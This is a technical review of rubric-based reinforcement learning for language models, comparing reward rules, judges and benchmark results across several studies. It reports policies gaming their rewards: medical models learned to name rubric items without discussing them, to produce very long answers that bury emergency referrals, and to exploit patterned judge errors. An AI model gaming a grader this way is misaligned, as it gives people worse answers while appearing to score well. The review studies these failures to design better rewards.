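To keep the list short, the system retains the added criteria whose verdicts vary most within the group. With yes/no verdicts on eight rollouts, a criterion that four rollouts meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single rollout meets has 0.33. If all eight meet a criterion or all eight fail it, the standard deviation is 0 and the system drops the criterion, since it can't help rank the rollouts. The system can therefore drop an important criterion because every rollout fails it, but the first set of criteria is exempt, which limits the damage.

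The policy first learned to imitate 16,000 transcripts of GPT-5 doing research. Reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions followed.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After imitation | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
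| Average | 31.9 | 54.5 | 65.6 |

The paper gives 53.9 as the average after imitation, but the four scores average 54.5. Rubric training added 11.1 points, about half as much as imitation did. Its final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 for the imitation stage, though the 136 hours don't account for the price of the GPT-5 transcripts.

Earlier work had found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so Shao and colleagues also tested random rewards as a control, and rubric rewards did better. Using only the first set of criteria, without evolving ones, lowered scores by up to 2 points over 2,500 steps, and the gap was still widening. The method also worked without a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B both wrote the criteria and judged them, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models.

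Short runs can be misleading about how broadly a model improves. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with fixed criteria based on web searches, and its average score across the four benchmarks rose by 2.0 points. ScholarQA rose by 9.4 points, while the other three benchmarks moved by between −1.7 and +0.4. All the training questions in that run came from a collection about scientific literature, the subject of ScholarQA. Using a single general rubric for every question left the average unchanged and lowered three of the four scores. In the full-length run, which used a wider range of questions, all four scores rose by at least 6 points.

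### Research plans and scientific documents

Research plans have no answer key, and carrying one out may take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, drew their grading criteria from published papers. A model read each paper and wrote down its research goal and the features a good plan would need. A second model kept the ten best criteria. One goal is to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools, and one of its criteria is that the method must determine when to stop revising.

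The policy, again Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given only the goal. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model that was also given the criteria. Goel and colleagues reason that checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one, so a policy can learn from a judge no more capable than itself. For each criterion, the judge listed any of seven general faults, such as vagueness or needless cost, that it found in the relevant part of the plan. It counted the criterion as met only if it found none. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans over 750 words. In early runs without that limit, plans grew much longer.

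Goel and colleagues trained a model on 6,872 goals from machine learning papers, then had 25 experts compare its plans with those of the untrained model, a check that is rare in this field. The experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's.

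Goel and colleagues add that where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. This is about what the 70% figure implies. If each expert independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, we would expect about 34 unanimous votes for it and 3 against.

The experts favoured the trained model on meeting the stated requirements (77%) and on soundness (73%), but on feasibility they favoured it only 36% of the time, because its plans contained more unnecessary steps. The judge's scores did not reflect this. Its scores for economy of cost and effort rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the reward, fell.

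Goel and colleagues relied on three stronger models as graders for medical papers and for recent preprints in eight subjects. The paper reports relative gains over the untrained model of 10–15% in its results section and 12–22% in its abstract. Training on medical goals also raised scores on machine learning goals by 15%, which suggests that the policy learned general planning habits, such as being specific, more than facts about a field. However, any single verdict from these graders deserves little trust, because their majority vote on the machine learning plans agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

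In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues also built rubrics from documents, in this case about 100,000 scientific and technical texts from a US government archive. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using a judge that was given source material the policy was not. The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests that have known answers and were not drawn from the corpus.

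### Instructions with many constraints

Some requests are hard only because they contain many requirements. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,000 such prompts, mostly for business writing and scheduling, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and so has an interest in the result.

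The experts tested each criterion on the judge before using it. The criterion's writer graded a sample response by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict, then edited the response to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the writer had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants count.

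Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the share of criteria met as the reward. On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times the size, without this training, scored 73.9%. This was a single run, and Mehta and colleagues trust the rough size of the gain more than the exact figure.

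The policy also improved on two benchmarks by other authors that give no partial credit. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. Training with partial credit therefore went along with an increase in fully correct responses. The largest gain within MultiChallenge, 22 points, was in retaining an instruction from earlier in the conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of nineteen requirements in one message takes the same skill as doing so over many messages.

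In a much smaller experiment, the size of the gain depended on how it was measured. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a toolkit for grading with rubrics, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The 50 training steps required roughly 95,000 verdicts, which cost about $12. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30.

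Rao and Callison-Burch measured ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts and reported the best, so some of the 0.039 difference is probably luck. When they generated new responses from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the difference shrank to 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero with so few prompts (p = 0.24).

The trained model's validation responses were 33% shorter, averaging 733 tokens instead of 1,097, so its higher score didn't come from padding. Rubrics usually lengthen responses, as Goel and colleagues found, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. But response length showed no steady trend over the run, so the drop may be specific to the checkpoint that Rao and Callison-Burch selected.

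### Office work through software tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by looking up an order and issuing a refund. Surge AI's CoreCraft simulates a company's customer-support systems for agents, and experts write the criteria for each task. Weak models tend to skip a step or misread an empty result. One searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database has "VortexLabs", and gave up. A criterion for the search step can credit a rollout that tries another spelling, even if the rollout later fails the task.

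Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters and by far the largest policy in any of these studies. They trained it on CoreCraft tasks for one pass through the data, with 16 rollouts per task and GPT-5-mini as the judge. Its score on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

The paper's general reward formula divides criteria into three kinds. If *s*꜀ is 1 when a response meets criterion *c* and 0 otherwise, the reward is

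$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c + \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c - \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - s_c)$$

Mehta and colleagues explain that a bonus criterion adds reward when it is met, a penalty criterion subtracts reward when it is violated, and neither changes the reward otherwise. This distinction disappears under GRPO, as it does for HealthBench's subtracted penalties, and only the sizes of α and β affect the update.

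Rubrics are also used beyond text. The survey by Shan and Shao lists several methods for models that interpret images and one, with criteria about sound, for an audio model.

### Which gains hold up under an outside check

When a policy scores higher on rubrics like the ones it trained on, with the same judge, it may have become better at the task or better at satisfying that judge. Distinguishing between the two requires a different grader. The table sorts the results by grader, from most to least independent. Gains are in percentage points or benchmark points unless marked otherwise.

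| Grader | Study | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Goel and colleagues | Preferred in 70% of comparisons |
| Official tests of tool use | Mehta and colleagues (agent) | +4.5, +6.8 and +7.4 |
| Known short answers | Shao and colleagues | +3.3 on average |
| Known answers in maths, science and code | Huang and colleagues | −0.4 on average |
| Benchmark rubrics by other authors | Shao and colleagues | +11.1 on average |
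| Benchmark rubrics by other authors | Mehta and colleagues (constraints) | +8.4 and +10.1 |
| Similar rubrics, stronger judges | Goel and colleagues | +10–15% (relative) |
| Similar rubrics, second judge | Rao and Callison-Burch | +2.3, inconclusive |
| Similar rubrics, same judge | Rao and Callison-Burch | +3.9 |

Only Goel and colleagues had people compare the models' outputs, and they did so only for machine learning plans. Huang and colleagues write that they collected human ratings at scale and that standard benchmarks did not consistently match those ratings, but they publish no figures. Human ratings would matter most in their study because it trained for a human-sounding tone.

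The agent results are the best evidence that a skill carried over. The three outside benchmarks cover function calls, retail customer service and long tasks with unfamiliar software. GLM 4.6 also became more reliable on the long tasks, as the share it completed in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

Shao and colleagues trained their policy with reinforcement learning only on questions that call for long reports, but it also improved on short factual questions. Most of that gain came from WebWalkerQA, which requires browsing through websites, where its score rose by 7.1 points. On SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts, its score rose by 0.4 points. The policy seems to have become better at searching, which both long and short questions require.

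The average change of −0.4 in Huang and colleagues' study combines larger gains and losses on individual benchmarks. The policy gained 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 0.8 on the 2025 one, which the paper presents as a bonus of rubric training, but lost 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.2 points is little more than one problem. Gunjal and colleagues found an improvement on GPQA-Diamond, but they trained on science questions, while Huang and colleagues trained for writing and conversation.

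### Rubric training or imitation

A developer with a set of prompts and good answers could skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune the policy to imitate the answers, which takes far less compute. Few studies compare the two methods on the same data.

Goel and colleagues compared imitation of reference plans with rubric training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. The untrained model met 12.0% of the criteria, compared with 3.4% after imitation and 21.7% after 100 steps of rubric training. The imitating model copied the style of the references, down to the same first word, but ignored explicit requirements in the goal.

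The reference plans used for imitation were weak, though. A model had written them as summaries of the papers, often leaving out important details, and they met only 24.1% of the criteria. With a larger judge and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the rubric-trained policy reached 29.7%. Imitating the reference plans couldn't be expected to produce a score above theirs, but a rubric can reward a plan that is better than any available example. When Goel and colleagues removed either the goal-specific criteria or the general list of faults, the score fell by 9 or 10 points, so the gain depended on both.

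Shao and colleagues' experiments give less direct evidence. On the long-form benchmarks, imitation helped little after the first half of the transcripts, so more transcripts of the same kind probably would not have produced the 11 points that rubric training added. Reinforcement learning straight from Qwen3-8B, without imitation, produced a large gain but ended below a run that had first imitated only 5% of the transcripts. Li and colleagues also trained by imitation first in *RubricHub*.

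Mehta and colleagues' experts wrote a reference response for each prompt before writing its criteria, so the study could have compared its policy with a model fine-tuned on those responses, but it reports no such model. They also did not train a policy that earned a reward only when it met every criterion. Huang and colleagues compare their policy with the same model before training and with a larger one, DeepSeek-V3, but not with a fine-tuned version of the same model. In both studies, fine-tuning or a simpler reward might have produced part of the gain.

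### What developers disclose

Several of these studies come from companies that build or supply large models. Goel and colleagues work mainly at Meta's research laboratories, and Huang and colleagues work at the Chinese company Ant Group. Both groups describe experiments on open models, which doesn't establish that either company trains its main products this way. Goel and colleagues also cite the developers of Kimi, a Chinese family of models, for using rubrics to grade writing during training. Such a citation confirms that developers use the method but doesn't show how much it contributed.

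The studies differ in how much outsiders can check. Shao and colleagues released their model, data, rubrics and code, and Goel and colleagues released their goals and criteria. Huang and colleagues released the trained model and sample rubrics but drew their prompts from a private collection of more than 900,000. Surge AI released its 75 benchmark prompts, but its data availability statement does not mention the 1,000 training prompts. Without those prompts, another team can test whether a trained model is better but can't rerun the training with a different reward.

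## Should a rubric pay for each criterion or only for all of them together?

Most rubric rewards add up points for each criterion. When the task is to follow explicit instructions, rewarding only responses that meet every criterion has usually worked as well as summing points, or better. Medical advice is a harder case. One policy trained on summed points learned to meet easy criteria and neglect the main decision, and judging related criteria together only partly corrected this.

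### Five rules and two answers

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and it is spreading to his left arm. The rubric has eight criteria of equal weight. The decisive one is telling him to call an ambulance now. The other seven are easy: telling him not to drive, to have someone stay with him, to sit down, to loosen tight clothing, and to note when the pain began, as well as listing possible causes and naming risk factors such as smoking. Answer A meets all seven and suggests seeing a doctor next week. Answer B is a single sentence telling him to call an ambulance now.

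The first two rules are the weighted sum and all-or-nothing, which is the product of the verdicts. A third rule averages those two. A fourth sorts the criteria into bundles and pays for a bundle only if the response meets everything in it. If *W*ₖ is the total weight of bundle *k* and *c*ⱼ the verdict on criterion *j*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The fifth rule is a veto, which keeps the weighted sum but sets the reward to 0 if the response has a serious failure, in this case not calling for an ambulance. The bundles are getting help (ambulance, not driving, company), waiting (sitting, clothing, time) and explanation (causes, risk factors).

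| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Weighted sum, 1.0 for the ambulance and 0.3 for the rest | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Average of equal-weight sum and all-or-nothing | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Bundles | 0.625 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum with a veto | 0 | 0.125 |

Only the veto ranks answer B above answer A. Bundling lowers answer A's score, but it reduces answer B's to zero because B completes no bundle. A heavier weight on the ambulance criterion would put B ahead only if that criterion outweighed the other seven combined, and the labels and weights that Gunjal and colleagues use don't allow that here.

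The bundle formula becomes the weighted sum when each bundle holds one criterion, and all-or-nothing when a single bundle holds them all. Under GRPO, the averaged rule gives different advantages from the weighted sum only if some rollout in the group meets every criterion. If none does, the all-or-nothing half of the average is 0 for every rollout, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the factor of one half on the weighted sum.

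### How rare is a perfect response?

If a policy meets each of eight independent criteria half the time, it meets all eight in 0.4% of rollouts. About 94% of groups of 16 rollouts would then contain no success, so an all-or-nothing reward would give them no signal. With the three bundles above, 43% of rollouts would complete at least one bundle, and almost every group would contain such a rollout.

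In practice, rubric criteria aren't independent. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B meets 79% of the criteria on the instruction-following benchmark AdvancedIF, which has about 7.6 per prompt. If the criteria were independent, about 17% of responses would meet all of them, but 44% did, because failures cluster on certain prompts and responses. An all-or-nothing reward therefore produces more successes than independence would predict, but many of them come from easy prompts, and all the responses to a hard prompt can still fail.

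Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict on every rollout in a group. Under a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every rollout's score, so the other criteria still rank the rollouts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single criterion that every rollout fails gives them all 0, so the prompt provides no signal even if the rollouts differ on the other criteria.

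### All-or-nothing for following instructions

The best-known direct comparison is Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of the same name and a training method called RIFL. The benchmark has 1,645 prompts in three categories: requests with six or more instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). People wrote all the prompts and rubrics. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

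RIFL needed rubrics and a verifier for a much larger set of training prompts, so He et al. fine-tuned one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics like those of human experts and another to check responses. For the verifier's training data, annotators judged responses on each criterion and gave a reason for each verdict. The verifier was first trained to imitate these annotations on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, receiving partial credit equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'.

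On held-out responses, agreement with human verdicts (F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, which grades the benchmark, reached 0.723.

The policy was a third copy of Llama 4 Maverick. The figures are the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

| Reward | Many instructions | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Reported average |
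|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

He and colleagues suggest that an all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy to meet the whole rubric instead of a subset, which is what the benchmark measures. They also suspect that the share of criteria met is a noisier reward because the verifier can be wrong about any one criterion. The second explanation is less convincing on its own, since one wrong verdict can also turn an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

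The benchmark favours the reward that matches its scoring rule. A policy rewarded for the share of criteria it meets might have met more criteria overall while producing fewer perfect responses, but the comparison doesn't include how many criteria each policy met overall.

Two rows of the table also look wrong. In the "average of the two" row, the three category scores average 52.8, but the table reports 55.7. The first category's score is also 55.7, so it may be a copying error; a score of 64.3 would produce the reported average. If the average is wrong instead, this reward did slightly worse than the share of criteria. In the last row, "many instructions" is 11 points below the untrained model and "earlier instructions" is 13 points above it. These two scores may have been swapped, because every other model in the paper scores higher on "many instructions" than on "earlier instructions".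 Neither problem affects the 4.5-point gap between all-or-nothing and the share of criteria, but that gap comes from one reported result per reward, and He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

RIFL also adds two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that the response contain no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and the other that it not be cut off at the end. With an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either one gets nothing. If the reward were the share of criteria met, failing one would lower it by only about a tenth on a rubric of average length.

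*Rubrics to Tokens* repeated the comparison with three smaller policies and reported both measures on AdvancedIF.

| Policy | Perfect responses: share reward | Perfect responses: all-or-nothing | Criteria met: share reward | Criteria met: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0% | 47.3% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9% | 32.1% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.3% | 35.3% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

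The all-or-nothing reward produced more perfect responses in two of the three comparisons, by little more than a point each. It did no worse on the share of criteria met, so its advantage here didn't depend on using a measure that favoured it. When two other benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, are included, it produced more perfect responses in seven of nine comparisons.

The largest difference was on IFEval with the Llama policy, where the all-or-nothing reward reached 76.2% and the share reward reached 68.2%, below the untrained model's 70.6%. The share-reward run became unstable, and accuracy on its own rollouts dropped sharply. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes this to ambiguity, because two responses that meet different halves of a rubric get the same reward. The two Qwen runs had the same ambiguity but still improved, so it can't be the whole cause.

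These policies all gave many perfect responses at the start of training, from 29% to 51% on AdvancedIF. The results match the comparisons of pass rates in code, where partial credit also added little for policies that could already solve many problems. The results don't show what happens when a policy almost never gives a perfect response.

### Medical answers that score higher and get worse

Medical rubrics are longer, and their criteria differ more in importance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from *RubricHub* and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which check, for example, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

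When the reward summed the scores on each criterion, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and responses became four times as long. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, bundles a rubric's criteria. Before training, a language model sorts them into two to five bundles that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each bundle as one description ending with a failure clause, which names an error that voids the bundle, such as delaying urgent care. During training the judge gives one yes/no verdict per bundle, and the reward is the weighted share of bundles passed.

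Bundling changes which improvements pay. If the criteria are independent and the policy meets criterion *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected reward rises with *p*ᵢ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Improving on one criterion in a bundle raises the expected reward only in proportion to the chance that the policy meets the others. The "getting help" bundle, for example, has three of the rubric's eight equal weights. If the policy calls for an ambulance 10% of the time and meets each of the other two criteria 50% of the time, raising the ambulance criterion by ten percentage points adds 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.009, to the expected reward. The same improvement in telling him not to drive adds about 0.002. Under the plain sum, either improvement adds 0.0125.

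Within a bundle, the rarest criterion therefore carries the largest reward. But strictness again makes both rewards smaller than they are under the sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. A harmless paraphrase raised the reward by about 1 point on a 100-point scale under each rule.

| Edit | Summed criteria | Bundles, original wording | ProRubric |
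|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The summed score rises a lot when an answer adds name-dropping and barely falls when it removes the main recommendation. ProRubric narrows the gap between that gain and loss, but by these averages an answer could still make both edits and keep the same score.

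Each training result below is the mean of three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Bundles, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, four grades per bundle | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
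| ProRubric, a single bundle | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |
| One 1–10 rating of the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Every ProRubric run beat every summed run on appropriateness. Strictness doesn't seem to be the reason, because grading each bundle from 0 to 3 worked as well as a yes/no verdict. So did a single graded rating based on the whole rubric, which was also the best method for Gunjal and colleagues. In all the better versions, the judge considers criteria together and no criterion earns points alone.

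Under the single-bundle version's strict reward, all rollouts in a group received the same reward about two thirds of the time, yet coverage ended only 1.5 points below ProRubric's. This reward was less strict than a product of about 30 separate verdicts, because the judge read one paragraph and gave an overall yes or no.

### Other explanations for the fall

Longer answers don't seem to explain the summed policy's appropriateness score. Halving the response limit made its answers 42% shorter, but the score hardly changed, at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing duplicates didn't help either (25.3).

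The size of the fall depends on the judge. Another grader, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the untrained model 33.7, the summed policy 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the bundles with original wording 22.4, so the evidence that rewriting the criteria helps in medicine is weak. Under summed criteria, appropriateness fell by only 8 points when scored by a grader from the same family as the training judge, compared with 28 when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65).

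For the policy trained on the summed reward, a penalty for drifting from the starting model (the KL penalty) restored appropriateness only at its strongest setting. Appropriateness reached 49.3 there, but coverage fell to 28.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty works by stopping the policy from learning. That explanation fits the summed-reward results better than the ProRubric results. At a middle setting of the penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping almost half of its gain in coverage.

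Fine-tuning on *RubricHub*'s sample responses, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than the untrained model and every model trained with a rubric reward in the study. It also matched ProRubric on the ordinary HealthBench score. The sample responses had been selected by rubric score, so high coverage and appropriate answers can go together. However, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MedQA's medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

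### Why bundling recovered only part of the loss

ProRubric still ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this to the reward still being a sum across bundles, which lets a response gain by adding material for another bundle. The single-bundle version casts doubt on this explanation, because it has no other bundle to add material for, yet its appropriateness (36.9) and length were about the same as the multi-bundle version's.

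The missing criteria are a more likely cause. Training rubrics list what a good answer should contain, but few penalise whatever else it contains. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with summed criteria and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage didn't fall. With summed criteria, the addition raised appropriateness about as much as bundling the original criteria did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is nearly the same as the consensus criteria used in the test.

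The untrained model, which scored 54.1, gives short, cautious answers that miss most of what the detailed rubrics require. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

The fall occurs only on some tasks. On a general measure of focus and relevance, training with summed criteria lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four. In science, bundling the criteria in their original wording recovered little of the loss, so rewriting them mattered there. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is the aim, summed criteria stayed ahead by 1.8 points.

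### Vetoes

A failure clause voids one bundle, but a stronger veto cancels the whole reward. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a veto to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images. Each question has about seven criteria covering what the image shows, whether the reasoning follows and whether the response obeys the instructions. The reward combines a binary score for the final answer with a weighted sum over the positive criteria. If the judge confirms a pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't there, the response loses both parts of the reward.

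Answer A in the chest-pain example needed a veto. Under a veto, correct details can't make up for the failure, but responses without the failure still earn partial credit. A veto works only if someone has named the failure in advance, and the judge's mistakes on that one criterion have a large effect.

Adding rubrics to the answer reward raised the average on four general and academic benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74. Tian and colleagues compare rewards with and without rubrics and two ways of assigning credit, so the veto's contribution can't be determined from these figures. Removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between its runs.

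### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Examiners have long known that two students with the same number of correct answers may differ in ability. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, models each question by its difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Yazdani and colleagues apply this to rubrics in a method called Rubric Response Theory. They assume that each response has a single hidden quality *z*, and that it meets criterion *j* with probability

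$$P(c_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where *b*ⱼ is the difficulty, *a*ⱼ the discrimination, and Φ the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the training code updates it from new verdicts as the policy improves. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior that most responses are near average.

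With three criteria of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, equal discrimination of 1 and a standard normal prior, a response that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets about 0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both two thirds. A response that meets only the hardest criterion gets about −0.25, and one that meets only the easiest gets about −0.34. The reward is therefore lower when a strong response misses an easy criterion instead of a hard one, and higher when a weak response meets a hard criterion instead of an easy one.

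With the similar logistic curve, difficulty no longer affects the ranking, and the method orders responses exactly as a sum weighted by discrimination would.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than GRPO with summed points, averaged over four datasets. The summed reward directly optimises this measure if all weights are equal. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run, so the gain may not be reliable.

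The evidence is stronger that the method can reduce the amount of judging. The model can predict which criteria will be most informative about the current rollouts and skip the rest. Judging half the criteria this way kept the average score within 0.1 points of that from judging all of them and summing the points. It also shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science data, compared with judging all the criteria under the same method.

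Discrimination measures how much a verdict reveals about overall quality, not how much the criterion matters to the user. The method also always raises the reward when a response meets one more criterion. In the chest-pain example, it would rank answer A far above answer B unless the ambulance criterion had very high discrimination. It refines the ranking of responses when all the criteria reflect the same quality, but it doesn't address a criterion that should override the others.

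### Credit for the right part of a response

Every rule so far produces one number, which GRPO applies to the whole response. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second model to estimate how relevant each token is to each criterion. That model's training examples include responses that a language model changed just enough to break one requirement.

For each criterion *k*, a token's score is its relevance *p*, counted as positive if the response meets the criterion (*s*ₖ = 1) and negative if it doesn't (*s*ₖ = −1). The method standardises these scores across the tokens of the response, averages them over the *n* criteria and adds half the result to the usual advantage *A*ᵢ:

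$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{0.5}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_k\, p_{k,t} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The second term compares tokens within one response, so it can still provide some training signal when every rollout in the group has the same reward, including when all-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout zero.

On AdvancedIF, token credit raised the proportion of perfect responses by 0.2 to 2.7 points when the overall reward was all-or-nothing, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points when it was the share of criteria met. Without token credit, the all-or-nothing reward had done better, but with it the share reward did better for both Qwen policies. The share reward may therefore have lagged partly because it didn't show which passage earned the points. The extra model that scores relevance increased computing time by 8.5%. Its accuracy matters, since random relevance scores cut Qwen3-4B's result on IFEval from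 83.0% to 70.4%.

Tian and colleagues use a coarser version, in which the judge identifies the sentence that supports each verdict and that criterion's credit applies to everything up to the end of that sentence. They also standardise each criterion's scores separately before adding them, which gives more influence to criteria that few or nearly all rollouts meet. Together, these changes added 0.3 points to the benchmark average.

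Assigning credit to particular tokens works best when a specific word or phrase breaks a rule, as when a response uses a forbidden word. If a response must be entirely in capitals, every token is relevant, and standardising the relevance scores within the response leaves almost no signal. Omissions are harder still, because no words in the response correspond to what is missing. In one published example, the response had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:", and the relevance scores collapsed across the whole text. Answer A's failure to mention an ambulance is also an omission.

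## How do errors by the judge affect training?

A judge can make a false positive error, accepting a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or a false negative error, rejecting one that it does meet. Random errors mostly slow training. A much smaller number of errors that follow a pattern, such as accepting any response that contains a certain word, can ruin a policy because the policy learns the pattern.

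### Random errors in a summed score

Let FP be the chance that the judge accepts an unmet criterion, and FN the chance that it rejects a met one. If both chances are the same for every criterion and every response, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}) \times \text{true score}$$

If the judge passes 10% of unmet criteria and fails 20% of met ones, a response that meets every criterion averages 0.8, one that meets half of them averages 0.45, and one that meets none averages 0.1. These averages are in the right order, but they are shifted and closer together than the true scores. GRPO removes the shift by subtracting the group's mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also restore the spacing if the judge's errors didn't add their own variation to the scores. Good responses therefore still get positive advantages on average,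 but smaller ones than they would from a perfect judge.

Averaging over criteria reduces the random part of the judge's error, as long as errors on different criteria are independent. If the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, the standard deviation of a perfect response's score is 0.22 with one criterion, 0.077 with eight and 0.040 with thirty.

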